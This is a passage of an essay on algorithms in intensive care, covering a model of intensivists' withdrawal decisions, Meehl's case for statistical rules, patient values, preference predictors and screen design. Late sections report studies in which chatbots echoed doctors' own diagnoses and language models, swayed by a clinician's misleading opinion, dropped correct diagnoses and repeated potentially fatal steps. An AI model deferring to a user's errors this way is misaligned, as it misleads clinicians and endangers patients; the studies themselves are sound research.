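From these 900 choices the team estimated a multinomial logit model, a standard method for explaining choices among several options. It gives continuing a score C and a trial a score T, and fixes the score for withdrawal at zero. Each score is a constant plus the sum of the patient's levels on the 12 criteria, each multiplied by a weight. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

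P(continue) = e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1)

The weight for patient or family values in C is −3.28. It applies when the answer on the form is that future disabilities are most likely unacceptable, rather than possibly acceptable. That answer multiplies the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing treatment by about 0.04 (e^−3.28). Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of continuing would become about 9 to 1 in favour of withdrawing.

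The woman with pneumonia can serve as an example. Assume that she is slightly frail, had more than five years to live before she fell ill, is not improving, has limited suffering and needs a few more weeks in the unit. Her doctors expect her to need dialysis and to have mild heart, moderate lung and some neurological impairment. With her age set to 70, the nearest level in the model, the published weights give these predictions:

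| Future disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 45.6% | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 7.6% | 24.7% | 67.7% |

A doctor using the system fills in the 12 criteria and sees on the screen what percentage of intensivists would continue treatment. In the team's own example, the figure is 9 per cent. Colours show which criteria point towards continuing or withdrawing treatment, and how strongly.

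The percentage is an estimate, though it looks like a count of colleagues, and it may describe a case that none of the 36 doctors has seen. The model also predicts individual choices only moderately well. Its published fit implies that it typically gave a probability of about 45 per cent to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three options. Real decisions also depend on things the form leaves out, such as the diagnosis and how the patient has responded over several days.

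Decisions made with the system are also less consistent than they seem. The answer about values changes the prediction more than any other single step on the form, and the Swedish specialists said that intensivists differ in how they read patients' preferences. Two doctors who understood the woman's daughter differently would enter different answers and get opposite majorities.

### Exposing values or creating a norm

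The case for the system is that it makes doctors' values visible. In the planning sessions, intensivists said that expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. Age had a larger effect than any other criterion. With frailty, life expectancy and expected impairments held constant, the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it were about 0.4% as high for an 85-year-old as for a 40-year-old. The model assumes equal steps between age levels, which the team found was not quite accurate. The doctors may have used age as a sign of medical risks that the form did not mention, or they may have thought that an old person has less claim to months of intensive treatment. Many people would reject the second reason, but colleagues can only debate it once they know how strongly age affects their decisions.

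The objection is that a description of what doctors do can become a rule about what they should do. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may unintentionally reinforce majority opinions. They think it helps that the screen shows a percentage instead of recommending a decision, but a percentage may be harder to dismiss. A doctor can reject a recommendation because the software might be wrong, whereas a doctor who sees a figure of 9 per cent may conclude that most colleagues would disagree. This would put the most pressure on the younger Swedish doctors who already feared their colleagues' criticism. The percentage could also matter legally, because in many places the professional standard determines whether treatment is futile, and the percentage appears to measure that standard.

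A judgement is also not right just because most doctors share it. Goldberg's models could improve on the psychologists because each patient had a correct diagnosis, but there is no correct answer to how much disability makes a life not worth prolonging. Doctors' views may also differ from those of the people they treat. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawing treatment, and they recommend testing the model with patients and the public.

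The team did not test the screen's effect on decisions, so we don't know how strongly the percentage would influence doctors. They cite a study of doctors' professional networks that suggests colleagues have at least a modest influence on end-of-life care. In Nagendran's experiment with sepsis doses, seeing what other doctors had prescribed made less difference than seeing the AI's advice, but withdrawing treatment is harder to reverse than a dose, which can easily be corrected an hour later.

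The model's benefit and danger come from different uses. A unit can use it in a staff meeting to discuss how much weight its doctors give to age, when no patient's treatment depends on the discussion. Doctors face pressure to conform when they see the model's percentage while deciding about a particular patient. Before a hospital uses the model for such decisions, somebody should test whether doctors who would have continued treatment change their minds when they see that only 9 per cent of their colleagues would do the same.

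## When a doctor ought to follow the algorithm

Knowing why doctors follow algorithms isn't enough to decide when they should. A doctor who does so out of fear of a lawsuit may still be giving the right treatment, and resisting the pressure may harm the patient. The best argument for deferring to an algorithm comes from psychology and is more than 70 years old.

### The argument from accuracy

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple statistical rules predicted how people would behave, for example whether a paroled prisoner would reoffend. He considered only questions with a few possible answers, and only cases where the experts and the rules used the same information. The rules were seldom worse than the experts and often much better.

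Some of these rules were very crude. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also judged prisoners, but they could answer "uncertain". When they predicted that a man would violate parole, one was right 30 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. Burgess's method also achieved 51 per cent, although it made a prediction for every man.

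Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. According to Recht's summary, experts were substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent of the 136 comparisons.

A doctor may have a duty to follow an algorithm that chooses treatments better than the doctor does. Suppose an algorithm chooses the better of two treatments for 80 patients in 100, a doctor does so for 70, and one in ten wrong choices kills the patient. A doctor who always decides alone then loses one more patient in every 100 than a doctor who always follows the algorithm. Few people would let a doctor withhold a drug with that benefit because of a hunch. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors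 should keep authority over algorithms, but it also says that refusing, without justification, to use a tool shown to reduce errors is a failure of professional responsibility.

Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition, because Meehl judged both sides by their average performance. Take 100 patients whose data look identical to an algorithm, and suppose that a share q of them die. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so a lower score is better. Predicting the same p for everyone gives an average score of

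q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q, the group's actual death rate. If 30 of the 100 die, predicting 30 per cent for everyone scores 0.21. A doctor who predicts 10 per cent for half of them and 50 per cent for the other half, on a hunch that has nothing to do with who dies, scores 0.25.

But suppose the doctor has noticed a real difference between the two halves, and 5 patients die in the first and 25 in the second. The same predictions then score 0.17, which beats the algorithm. Nobody can beat the rule using only the data it uses, but a doctor who knows something more can.

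### Broken legs

Meehl gave a famous example of when to ignore a statistical prediction. A table of past behaviour shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the table.

Something similar could happen to the woman in septic shock. Her blood pressure falls, and the software recommends more vasopressor. The nurse then sees that the line carrying the drug has come loose. The software relies on the record, which still shows the full dose even though she isn't receiving it. The doctor should have the line reconnected, and would be foolish to raise the dose first.

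The loose line is a good reason to override the algorithm because it is decisive, anyone can check it, and the software doesn't have that information. "She looks worse than her numbers" is a weaker reason, though it could be right. Meehl's answer to such claims was to count how often clinicians turn out to be right when they say a case is different.

In studies comparing experts with rules, the rules have mostly done better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions. In an experiment they cite by Leli and Filskov, a rule for diagnosing progressive brain damage from test results was right in 83 per cent of cases, and experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent. Experienced clinicians who could see the rule's answer improved to 75 per cent, but they would have done better by always following it.

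More recent evidence comes from courts and from stroke prevention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) examined doctors' departures from guidelines on blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat. They used data from eight randomised trials to estimate which patients benefited most, and found that differences in benefit did not justify most of the departures. Stricter adherence could prevent 24 per cent more strokes. Some doctors may have had good reasons that the trials did not measure, such as a patient's fear of bleeding, but there would have to be a great many such patients to explain the result.

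Unnecessary exceptions can make treatment decisions much less accurate. Suppose an algorithm is right for 80 patients in 100. If a doctor reverses 20 of its answers without any special insight, about 16 right answers become wrong and four wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 80 to 68 per cent. If the doctor reverses only five answers and is right about four of them, accuracy rises to 83 per cent.

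The other 10 per cent of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, so forbidding overrides would also make some decisions worse. But it is hard to know which doctors resemble those judges. It would take about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish reliably between a doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time and one who is guessing. An intensivist may need years to collect that many, and nobody learns what the right vasopressor dose was.

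It may be easier to identify the patients for whom doctors' judgement helps. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a method that groups patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart and then checks whether doctors can. In a sample of 724 patients, adding doctors' judgement for everyone reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding it only for some groups looked more promising.

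### Predicting death in intensive care

For a long time, intensive care was an exception to Meehl's finding. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors' predictions with those of scoring systems during a patient's first 24 hours. Doctors had an AUROC of 0.85 and the scoring systems had 0.63 in the seven studies that could be combined for this measure.

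This comparison differed somewhat from Meehl's because the doctors had information that the scores left out. They could also limit treatment for patients they expected to die, so some of their predictions may have been self-fulfilling.

Doctors are also better at ranking patients by risk than at judging absolute risk. In *PREMIUMS*, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked staff at a Belgian hospital to predict their patients' mortality. On average, staff predicted a 15.1 per cent risk of death in intensive care, but 8.5 per cent of patients died. A doctor could be excellent at telling which of two patients is sicker and still give both families too little hope.

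Doctors also differ in how well they rank patients by their chance of survival. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* reports on 201 patients whom doctors were considering for intensive care. The intensive care doctors' predictions of survival with intensive care had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the internists, who may have known the patients longer.

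Doctors and algorithms can make better predictions together than either can alone. *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2012) compared their predictions from the second to the seventh day in intensive care. The doctors' predictions had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.79 and the models' had 0.71 to 0.74, but models that included the doctors' predictions reached 0.80 to 0.83. If the two sets of predictions contain different information, a doctor loses some of it by either simply following the model or ignoring it.

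Newer algorithms have outperformed doctors at some tasks. *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, reports early results in which machine-learning models were better than intensive care clinicians at predicting imminent failure of the circulation or breathing. For acute kidney injury, HealthExec's *Algorithm guides care of ICU patients at risk of acute kidney injury* describes a study in which an algorithm only equalled the doctors, though it could correct their tendency to overestimate the risk. A doctor therefore has a fairly strong reason to defer to an early warning system that has beaten clinicians on similar patients, but only a weak reason to defer to a dosing system that nobody has tested properly at the bedside.

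A doctor's confidence is also some evidence that a prediction is accurate. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* summarises a study of 303 patients in five units, in which doctors and nurses predicted more accurately when they felt confident. Both groups were worst at predicting how well patients would be able to think six months later, which many patients would care about as much as survival.

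### The same prognosis, two right answers

Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether to continue treatment, because the decision also depends on what kind of life the patient would accept. Two patients might each have a 15 per cent chance of surviving, almost certainly with a lasting disability. One is a retired teacher who would be content in a nursing home as long as her grandchildren visited. The other is a farmer who has always said he would hate to depend on anyone.

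On a scale where 0 is dying now with good comfort care and 1 is a full recovery, the teacher rates her likely life after intensive care at 0.8 and the farmer rates his at 0.2. Weeks on a ventilator are unpleasant whether or not the patient survives, so treatment also carries a burden of 0.05 for each patient.

| | Teacher | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 15% | 15% |
| Value of the likely outcome | 0.8 | 0.2 |
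| Expected benefit | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Burden of treatment | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Balance | +0.07 | −0.02 |

The doctor should continue the teacher's treatment and stop the farmer's. Treatment is worth continuing when s × v is greater than b, where s is the chance of survival, v is the value of the outcome and b is the burden. The chance of survival must therefore be above 6.25 per cent for the teacher (0.05/0.8) and above 25 per cent for the farmer (0.05/0.2), so a better algorithm that revised the estimate from 15 to 20 per cent would change neither decision.

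Nobody can measure values this precisely, and people may also be wrong about their own. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) found that 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which few outsiders would expect. If the farmer would come to value his new life at 0.5, continuing treatment would have an expected benefit of 0.075 and would be better for him. A doctor could fairly tell him so, but if he understood and still refused, the doctor would have to stop, because a patient who is able to decide is entitled to refuse treatment even when he misjudges his future.

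Doctors also face such trade-offs long before anyone discusses withdrawing treatment. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* (2021) cites decisions about how hard to push a patient being weaned off a ventilator, and how often to take blood from someone so fragile that the tests may do harm. An algorithm can estimate the effects of each choice, but not how much discomfort a faster recovery is worth.

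### What an algorithm is told to aim for

An algorithm that recommends an action needs an objective, and in intensive care this is often survival to a fixed point, such as 90 days. In the terms of the example, this objective gives every survivor a value of 1 and every burden a value of 0. The algorithm would recommend continuing treatment for both the teacher and the farmer, however small the chance of survival. It would also count a death on day 91 as a success, and would score a death on the second day the same as a death after 12 weeks on a ventilator.

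A trial by Hutchinson and colleagues (2016) shows how much the choice of goal can matter. They studied about 400 patients with head injuries and dangerously high pressure inside the skull. Surgeons removed part of the skull in one group, while the other group continued with medical treatment.

| Six months later | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 26.9% | 48.9% |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% |
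| Severe disability, dependent on others | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Severe disability, independent at home | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Moderate disability or good recovery | 27.4% | 26.6% |

An algorithm that maximised survival would strongly recommend surgery, which saved 22 more patients in every 100. One that maximised the chance of moderate disability or better would rate surgery and the alternative almost the same. Both algorithms could predict every outcome equally well. About 14 of the 22 extra survivors were in a vegetative state or dependent on others, and patients disagree about whether surviving in that condition counts in favour of surgery.

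A doctor has more reason to follow an algorithm when nearly every patient would share its goal. In the first hours of septic shock, almost any patient would want the dose that gives the best chance of survival, so an algorithm proven to find that dose would deserve a great deal of deference. By the sixth day, a patient may no longer put survival above everything else. The doctor would then have much less reason to follow the algorithm's advice, even if it were just as accurate.

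### Algorithms that adapt to the patient

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that designers should make medical AI "value-flexible", so that each patient's values shape how it ranks treatments. Her main example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments for cancer patients. She objected that its ranking reflected a general aim of extending life, while some patients would rather avoid suffering. She feared that the computer would make decisions for patients after doctors had spent decades learning not to.

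Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, that McDougall had confused advice with a decision. Watson ranked the options, but the doctor and patient still chose the treatment. Di Nucci also thought machine learning could make treatment more personal, because it can use far more information about each patient than a general guideline does.

Patients and doctors usually start with the option at the top of a ranking, although Di Nucci is right that they are free to choose another. If they don't know what goal the ranking serves, they cannot correct for it. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* makes the related argument that leaving the final decision to doctors does not by itself protect their autonomy, because any advice influences them. It proposes a "value-aware" system that would discuss the trade-offs with the doctor.

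McDougall's proposal is harder to carry out in intensive care than in a cancer clinic, because most intensive care patients cannot say what they value. Turning values into numbers also makes the advice sensitive to small errors. In the example, treatment is worthwhile for anyone who values the outcome above one third (0.05/0.15), and no questionnaire can reliably distinguish a value of 0.3 from 0.4. The Amsterdam system takes the patient's values as an input, but it outputs what doctors would do given those values.

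A more modest solution would be to drop the ranking. The software could estimate the chances of death, dependence on others and living at home, and leave the doctor and family to weigh them. Someone would still have to choose which outcomes to list, but that choice would at least be visible.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient cannot decide, doctors in many countries ask the surrogate what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

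Making treatment decisions can also harm the surrogate. Wendler and Rid (2011) reviewed 40 studies and found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally, often for months or longer, most commonly from guilt or doubt about whether they had made the right choice.

Doctors who decide about resuscitation have similar problems. In *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at a university hospital, who reported personal bias, too little time, and too little knowledge of what patients wanted. Many were open to help from AI. Biller-Andorno and colleagues propose a model for such help, but set conditions for how hospitals develop and introduce it.

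The simplest tool of this kind would use only what similar people want. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) tested a rule that predicted people would want treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was roughly 78 per cent accurate, about the same as surrogates answering the same questions. Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would refine these predictions with facts such as the patient's age and sex.

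Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a person's own emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment choices, with the person's permission where possible. If the person later lost the ability to decide, the doctor or surrogate could describe the situation and ask the model what that person would want. Earp and colleagues expect this to be more accurate than a prediction from age and sex, and closer to the patient's own reasons. They had not built the model.

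Early tests of related systems are only partly encouraging. Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) gave language models descriptions of 50 invented patients who could not decide for themselves, including what each patient valued. Experts rated the models' recommendations 3.9 out of 5 for medical plausibility, but only 3.6 for reflecting those values. Because the patients were invented, nobody could check the recommendations against what a real person wanted.

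Other researchers have compared language models with real people, though on surveys rather than decisions about life support. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer a social survey as each of them. The model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time, which limits how accurate any predictor could be.

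A larger test in 2025 raises more doubt about the value of personal data. Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people who had answered hundreds of questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but a model given only each person's demographic details did just as well. The personal data did help predict who would score higher or lower than others, though the correlation with people's real answers was still only about 0.2. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a hospital that used such a predictor might serve its poorer patients worse.

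These percentages cannot be compared directly with the surrogates' 68 per cent. If 70 per cent of patients would want a certain treatment, a program that always answered "treat" would be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about individual patients. A fair test would put the same questions to patients, their surrogates and the predictor, and would report separately how often the surrogates and the predictor wrongly answered "stop". In October 2025, the news site Ars Technica reported that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington was developing a predictor intended for a Seattle trauma hospital, but that no patients had used it.

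### Autonomy and authority

Even if a predictor proved more accurate than surrogates at judging what patients would choose, critics would object that a prediction of someone's choice is not a choice. That is also true of a daughter's guess about what her mother would choose, so giving the daughter priority over a more accurate predictor requires a reason other than accuracy.

Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and very old patients what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. In one group of 646, 78 per cent wanted their family and doctor to decide, even if this meant departing from the patient's own stated preference, as did 71 per cent in another group of 513. Replacing the family with an algorithm that accurately predicts patients' treatment preferences would go against these patients' wishes, even if the aim was to respect them. Others might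 prefer the algorithm, perhaps to spare their children, and doctors could ask patients about this while they are still well.

Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) raised a different objection, that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence about what one person wants. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar argument about crime in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Allport wrote that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill answered such arguments in 1952 by asking how doctors could base treatment on earlier patients at all if every patient is unique.

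Hill's reply works well for prognosis but is less convincing for preferences, because people want others to respect their reasons as well as guess their conclusions. Earp and colleagues' version partly answers this objection by using the patient's own words, though they may date from a time when she was healthy and had never thought about a ventilator.

Another problem is how much authority a program's advice should have. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) considers programs that would advise on ethical dilemmas in place of a hospital's ethicist. Staff who may ignore the advice will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking for it. But if they must follow it, nobody can overrule the program when it is wrong.

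This dilemma seems exaggerated. People often change their minds because of advice they are free to reject, such as a second opinion. A daughter torn between two choices could learn something from a predictor without having to obey it. But Byrnes and Robinson are right to worry about how free she would be in practice. If a screen shows an 80 per cent chance that her mother would refuse further treatment, she may feel that she needs proof to disagree, and that having known her mother all her life is not enough.

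### Reasons for patients and families

Whatever doctors decide, they owe the patient or family an explanation. Byrnes and Robinson use a hospital case to show what a good explanation involves. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his drugs. He understood what this meant, and the nurses were distressed both by his refusal and by the idea of forcing him. The hospital's ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient to give a single life-saving dose. But staff would have had to force this patient twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could help in the long run only if he cooperated. With these reasons, the staff could explain to the family and to colleagues why his case was different.

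Byrnes and Robinson argue that even if a program had shown that it weighted autonomy above health, it could not have shown why. They compare this to saying that one football team beat another because it scored more points.

The comparison is good, but their claim that AI comes nowhere near such explanations is out of date. A current chatbot can easily write an argument like the ethicist's. The argument may not reflect how the program reached its answer, but that matters less than whether it is sound. A doctor who has checked the argument and agrees with it can give it to the family as a reason, wherever it came from. Saying that the algorithm advised the treatment adds nothing if the doctor cannot defend the argument.

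On questions of fact, an algorithm's track record can stand in for an explanation. Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that trials showed to be effective, without knowing how they work. Beil and colleagues consider an algorithm no more opaque in principle than human thinking, but add that a human can be asked to justify a conclusion. An intensivist could reasonably tell the daughter, "This program has been tested on many patients like your mother. It is wrong about one time in ten, and nothing I have seen today makes me think that she is an exception." The algorithm's advice is a reason here because the doctor has given the evidence for trusting it and checked for anything about the patient that would make it wrong.

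A doctor's agreement with an algorithm is a weaker reason to follow it than it seems. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistake in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. Before telling a family that "the computer agrees with me", a doctor should consider whether both relied on the same misleading test.

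To obtain consent, doctors normally have to disclose whatever is material, meaning what the person would consider important and what could influence the decision. According to *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (Lysaght, Lim and colleagues, 2019), it is unclear how much about an AI's workings, limitations and influence on the doctor meets that standard. Most families would have little use for a description of the software. But if the woman's 94 per cent risk of death comes from a model trained partly on patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, the doctor should tell her daughter, because knowing this could well change her decision.

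The same standard applies when the doctor rejects the advice. If the software estimates a better chance for the woman than the intensivist does, and the intensivist recommends stopping treatment, the doctor should tell the daughter both estimates and the reasons for trusting the lower one. A feeling about the patient would not be enough, because the decision cannot be reversed.

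## Presenting advice so that doctors still judge for themselves

A doctor who has checked an algorithm's advice can give it to a family as a reason for a treatment decision, but some screens make checking much easier than others. Designers can change when the advice appears, how it is worded, what evidence comes with it and whether it appears at all. An alternative is to train doctors, but wrong advice still affected those in Qazi's study after 20 hours of training. Researchers have tested only a few changes to the screen. Experts most often recommend making doctors decide before they see the advice, but the results have been disappointing.

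### Deciding before the advice appears

People tend to stay close to the first number or diagnosis they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If doctors commit to an answer first, the software's answer should work as new evidence instead of a starting point. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form an assessment before they consult an AI, and asks developers to design software that gives them the chance to do so.

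Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving doctors AI advice before and after they made their own assessment. They gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven doctors read an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before they wrote their own. The other 43 first wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its analysis and could revise their answers.

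Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 per cent. Those who decided first averaged 75 per cent before they saw the analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. The final difference of three points was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

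This doesn't refute Brode's advice. The chatbot alone averaged about 87 per cent, far more than unaided doctors, so anything that made doctors follow it more would raise their scores. Deciding first should help mainly when the AI is wrong. This trial was not designed to test that, and the team had not planted any errors.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) did test it. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their classification.

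Deciding first brought no overall gain. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent for the first ten recordings to 58 per cent for the last ten. For those last ten, participants who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. On its own, this gap could be due to chance (a simple test gives p = 0.09), but it is no sign of a benefit. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, although the picture on the screen did not match the sound for the last ten recordings.

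As the AI got worse, participants who decided first were no less accurate in their first answers, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that these participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's because they had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate.

Deciding before they see the advice probably protects doctors only when they have good reason to stand by their first answer. The intensivists at Imperial also decided first, and they could see that an extreme dose was far from the one they had just prescribed. Doctors can't make such a comparison with a faint heart murmur, and nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience. Whether doctors decide before or after seeing the advice does seem to matter in some tasks, including those Xu described to Columbia DBMI.

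Deciding first also takes time. In Everett's trial, doctors who did so spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the team excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds for each of 20 patients would make a ward round about half an hour longer. Intensivists who already have a dose in mind would need much less time, because they would only have to enter it. The hospital would also have a record of each doctor's first answer, which it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

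Software can also make people think by asking for their reasoning without giving an answer. Bihorac describes a 2026 trial by Fan and colleagues that analysed results from 389 of 496 fourth-year medical students in China. A week after losing access to the AI, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6 per cent succeeded, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9 per cent of those who had no AI.

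One case is weak evidence, and the trial measured learning rather than patient care. Still, the result is a reason to give junior doctors software that asks them questions when they have time to answer. Such questions may help less once a doctor has decided, as with the nurse's challenges at Imperial.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

A doctor who decides first can bias the AI's opinion by sharing their own. Everett's team had instructed the chatbot to analyse each case on its own before considering the doctor's view, and later checked 58 cases to see whether it had. The chatbot's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had received the doctor's list, compared with 3 per cent when it had received only the case.

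Agreement between a doctor and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right if the AI tends to repeat the doctor's answer, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen whether it has done so. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They agree in 65 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20), and when they agree they are right 92 per cent of the time (0.60/0.65). If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer half of the time, they agree far more often, but their shared answer is right only 82 per cent of the time.

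Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published case records. They gave each model a case alone, and then the same case with a clinician's opinion. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while the best version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected.

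The misleading opinions also included harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32 per cent of the steps that expert raters thought could kill a patient. When the team kept only the suggestions that a model made in more than half of 20 attempts, the figure fell to 5 per cent. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also restored accuracy in the three models on which the team tried it. Newer models have replaced those in this study and may be harder to mislead.

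The simplest remedy is for doctors to write down their own answer without showing it to the AI, and to give the AI only the facts of the case. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. The pathology experts in their experiment moved roughly that far.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining the independent judgements of a human and an AI instead of showing people the AI's advice. This prevents the AI from influencing the doctor's judgement. But the final decision would then come from a formula, and a doctor who received only the combined answer could explain little about it to the patient's family. In intensive care, it may be better for the doctor to call a colleague when the two judgements differ.

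### Flags instead of instructions

A screen can display an instruction to the doctor or only describe the model's findings. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this difference in wording protects people from a biased model. In the online study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

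The team randomly varied whether each summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants had no AI. The others saw output from either an unbiased model or one that the team had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The output was either an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag for risk of violence, which appeared only when the model found such a risk.

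The table gives the odds ratios for clinicians. A ratio of 1 means they called the police equally often for both kinds of men.

| Comparison | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Only the ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30 per cent of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 per cent of Black men. Non-experts showed the same pattern.

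Adam and colleagues checked whether flags worked only because clinicians ignored them all, including the good advice. They measured how much a suggestion to call the police changed the odds that clinicians did so. Instructions multiplied the odds by 2.82 when the model was biased and 2.74 when it was not, so clinicians followed both about equally. Flags multiplied the odds by 0.87 when the model was biased and 1.57 when it was not, so clinicians seem to have made a little use of the unbiased flags and none of the biased ones.

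The difference between good and biased flags is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, estimated from the published confidence intervals). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have dismissed the biased model because it recommended the police too often, in which case a subtler bias might have misled them. The two formats also differed in frequency as well as wording, since participants given instructions saw advice on every call, while those given flags saw it only on some.

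No later experiment seems to have repeated this comparison among doctors, but other changes in wording have had effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopt less of an AI's bias after such warnings. One of its experiments compared telling people how often the AI was wrong with telling them how often it was right. Schlicker's participants had read only that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, not that it would be wrong about one recording in 25.

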